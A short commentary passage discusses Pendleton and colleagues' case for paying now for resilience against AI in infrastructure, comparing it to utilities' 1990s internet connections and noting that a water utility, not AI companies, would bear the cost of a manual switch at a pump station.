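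Pendleton and colleagues argue that now is the time to pay for resilience, while companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and before it becomes too costly to change how infrastructure uses it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and created security problems that they still have. They are right about the timing, since a hand switch is much cheaper to fit while the pump station is being built. But most of the investment belongs to AI companies, and the water utility would have to pay for the switch.
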